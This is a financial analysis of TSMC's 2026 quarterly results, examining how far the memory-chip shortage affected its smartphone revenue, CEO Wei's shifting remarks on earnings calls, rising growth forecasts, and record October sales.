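Press reports overstated how much phones contributed to the record third quarter. In Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026), analysts attributed the record to AI demand and rising smartphone-related orders. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*, also named the new iPhones as a contributor. Phone orders rose from the previous quarter, but they accounted for only about NT$28 billion, or 13%, of the NT$224 billion increase in revenue. Compared with a year earlier, phones accounted for less than 3% of the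 increase measured in NT dollars and none of it in US dollars.

Revenue from TSMC's consumer electronics platform fell 12% in the third quarter. Expensive memory could have contributed, since televisions and similar devices need DRAM and their buyers care about price. But the drop may be seasonal, because the platform's revenue had fallen 20% in the third quarter of 2025. The platform is too small to affect TSMC's total revenue.

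### From "no impact" to "being challenged"

In April, Wei's prepared remarks were similar to those he made in January. He said TSMC was "very mindful" of rising component prices, especially in consumer and price-sensitive markets, and added that events in the Middle East had made the economy more uncertain.

Wei told Sunny Lin of UBS that the memory price increase "definitely has some impact" on price-sensitive markets. He described the phone and PC markets as softer but high-end phones as stronger.

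Lin had asked about TSMC's demand, but before Wei answered, Su restated her question as one about how memory prices affected the end market. Lai's question had also changed before Wei answered it in January. Wei's "some impact" in April therefore describes the market for phones and PCs, while his "no impact" in January described TSMC, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Wei was also more careful in April, because he acknowledged a softer market and claimed only that TSMC was well placed within it.

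In July, Wei said in his prepared remarks that consumer and price-sensitive markets were already "being challenged" by component prices and an uncertain economy. He did not repeat April's reassurance about high-end phones in those remarks, and moved straight on to AI demand, which he called "extremely robust".

In October, he said consumer and price-sensitive markets were still being hurt by higher component prices and economic uncertainty, according to 张's Chinese transcript. TSMC was therefore planning cautiously for 2027. In January, when Lai asked specifically about 2027, Wei had said there would be no impact. Cautious planning is not a retraction of that answer, but it fits poorly with how confidently he gave it.

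Wei's caution in October excluded the newest phone chips, and he named smartphones, alongside HPC and AI, as a source of strong demand for the 2-nanometer node. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported that TSMC had seen no sign of slowing demand for AI chips and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC thus warned about cheap devices and promised growth in advanced chips on the same call, much as it had in January.

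Wei described the market in gloomier terms on the three later calls, but TSMC gave no figure for the phone orders it had lost because of the memory shortage.

### Why the growth forecast kept rising

TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast on each of the three calls after January. The dollar amounts below are calculated by applying the forecast growth to 2025 revenue of $122.4 billion.

| Call in 2026 | Forecast growth in US dollars | Implied revenue |
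|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | Nearly $159 billion |
| April | Above 30% | More than $159 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40% | Slightly more than $171 billion |
| October | About 44% | About $176 billion |

Wei attributed the rising forecasts mainly to demand for AI and advanced nodes. From January to October, the expected total rose by about $17 billion, nearly half of TSMC's revenue from phone chips in 2025. The forecast could therefore have risen on every call even if memory prices had cost TSMC several billion dollars in phone revenue.

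TSMC's revenue was also slightly above the top of its quarterly forecast range in the first quarter, at the top in the second, and $0.9 billion above it in the third. Judged by total revenue, Wei's January answer seems too cautious.

TSMC's factories also became busier. Huang said in April that the first-quarter gross margin beat the forecast mainly because TSMC had used more of its capacity than expected. In July, he said utilization had risen slightly again. If phone makers gave up wafers during those months, other customers more than replaced them across the company. This is good evidence that AI orders protect TSMC when phone orders fall. It is weaker evidence about the older lines that make chips for cheap phones, because TSMC reports utilization only in general terms and demand for the newest nodes could hide idle capacity elsewhere.

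Wei's January argument relied on high-end phone buyers. The later forecasts rose because of customers that weren't making phones, so he could be right about TSMC's total revenue even if he was wrong about phones.

### What phones might have earned

Measuring the memory shortage's effect on TSMC's phone revenue requires an estimate of what that revenue would have been without the shortage. TSMC has not published one, and the measured effect depends heavily on the growth assumed.

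If phone revenue would otherwise have grown 14%, as it did in US dollars in 2025, it would have reached $11.3 billion in the third quarter, $1.6 billion more than TSMC actually earned from phones. That is a noticeable loss for the phone business but only 3% of the quarter's total revenue. The loss would be $0.7 billion with assumed growth of 5%, and $2.7 billion with 25%.

Over the nine months, the 14% assumption gives a loss of only $0.6 billion, because the first quarter was so strong. If phone makers bought early for fear of shortages, some of the summer weakness came from orders they had moved forward to the winter, and the nine-month figure would be the better measure. If the first-quarter orders mostly dated from before the memory crisis, the third quarter is more informative.

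Other changes affected phone revenue in the third quarter, and they don't all point the same way.

The move to the more expensive 2-nanometer node should have raised revenue, so the number of chips sold may have fallen by more than revenue, which fell 2%. If customers paid 5% more per chip on average, they bought about 7% fewer.

The rise in the new node's share of wafer revenue was worth roughly $2 billion in the third quarter, while phone revenue rose by only $0.8 billion. Either much of the new production went to customers outside the phone business, or the new phone processors largely replaced older ones. Both are plausible, since AMD also uses the node and Apple normally needs fewer of its old processors once it prepares a new generation.

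Apple launched its standard iPhone with the Pro models in September 2025, but launched only the Pro models and the foldable phone in September 2026. For that reason alone, TSMC may have delivered fewer processors before the 2026 launch, with the standard model's processors to follow later. This could easily account for a 2% decline.

If TSMC really had $1 billion of Apple chips waiting for DRAM in August, and most were still waiting at the end of September, the delay would also be enough to turn the fall in phone revenue into a rise. Another $1 billion would have made phone revenue 8% higher than a year earlier instead of 2% lower. But TSMC's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days during the quarter, which 张's transcript attributes mainly to higher wafer shipments. That doesn't support the idea of a large and growing stock of unfinished chips, though the total could still include a small one.

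The third-quarter decline is therefore weak evidence that the memory shortage reduced TSMC's phone revenue below its 2025 level. It is better evidence that growth slowed, because the slowdown had already begun in the second quarter, before any change in the September launch could have had much effect.

### Record sales in October and the fourth quarter

TSMC's total revenue growth has accelerated in the latest monthly figures. August revenue was 53.3% higher than a year earlier in NT dollars (TSMC, 2026). October revenue rose 59.7% to a monthly record of NT$586.9 billion, according to *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026).

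黃 attributed the October jump to orders for new iPhones as well as AI chips. TSMC's monthly reports don't separate the two, but iPhones are unlikely to explain most of it. Revenue rose NT$75 billion from September to October. Phone chips brought in an average of about NT$104 billion a month in the third quarter, so their revenue would have had to rise more than 70% in one month to produce the whole increase.

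TSMC expects revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, 58% more than a year earlier at the midpoint. Phone-chip revenue would need to grow about 10% from the third quarter to match the $10.7 billion of the fourth quarter of 2025. It grew about 7% over the same period last year. The same growth this year would bring it to $10.4 billion, a second small year-over-year decline in a row, though deliveries delayed from the summer could raise the total.

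Even so, TSMC's phone revenue for all of 2026 would be about 7% higher than in 2025. In its latest forecast, from December 2026, IDC expects total phone shipments to fall 14%. TSMC's phone revenue per phone shipped worldwide would then rise by about a quarter, from $28 to about $35. Part of that increase comes from the disappearance of cheap phones, which raises the average without adding to TSMC's revenue. The rest must come from more valuable chips, higher prices, or processors that phone makers have bought but not yet used.

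The last possibility matters for 2027 because customers with unused processors will order fewer. Higher prices may hide some of the effect on revenue. Unnamed sources told Nikkei Asia that TSMC would raise prices for both advanced and older nodes in 2027, with a base increase of 5–10%, according to CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026). If phone customers pay 7% more per chip and buy 5% fewer chips, TSMC's phone revenue will still rise by nearly 2%.
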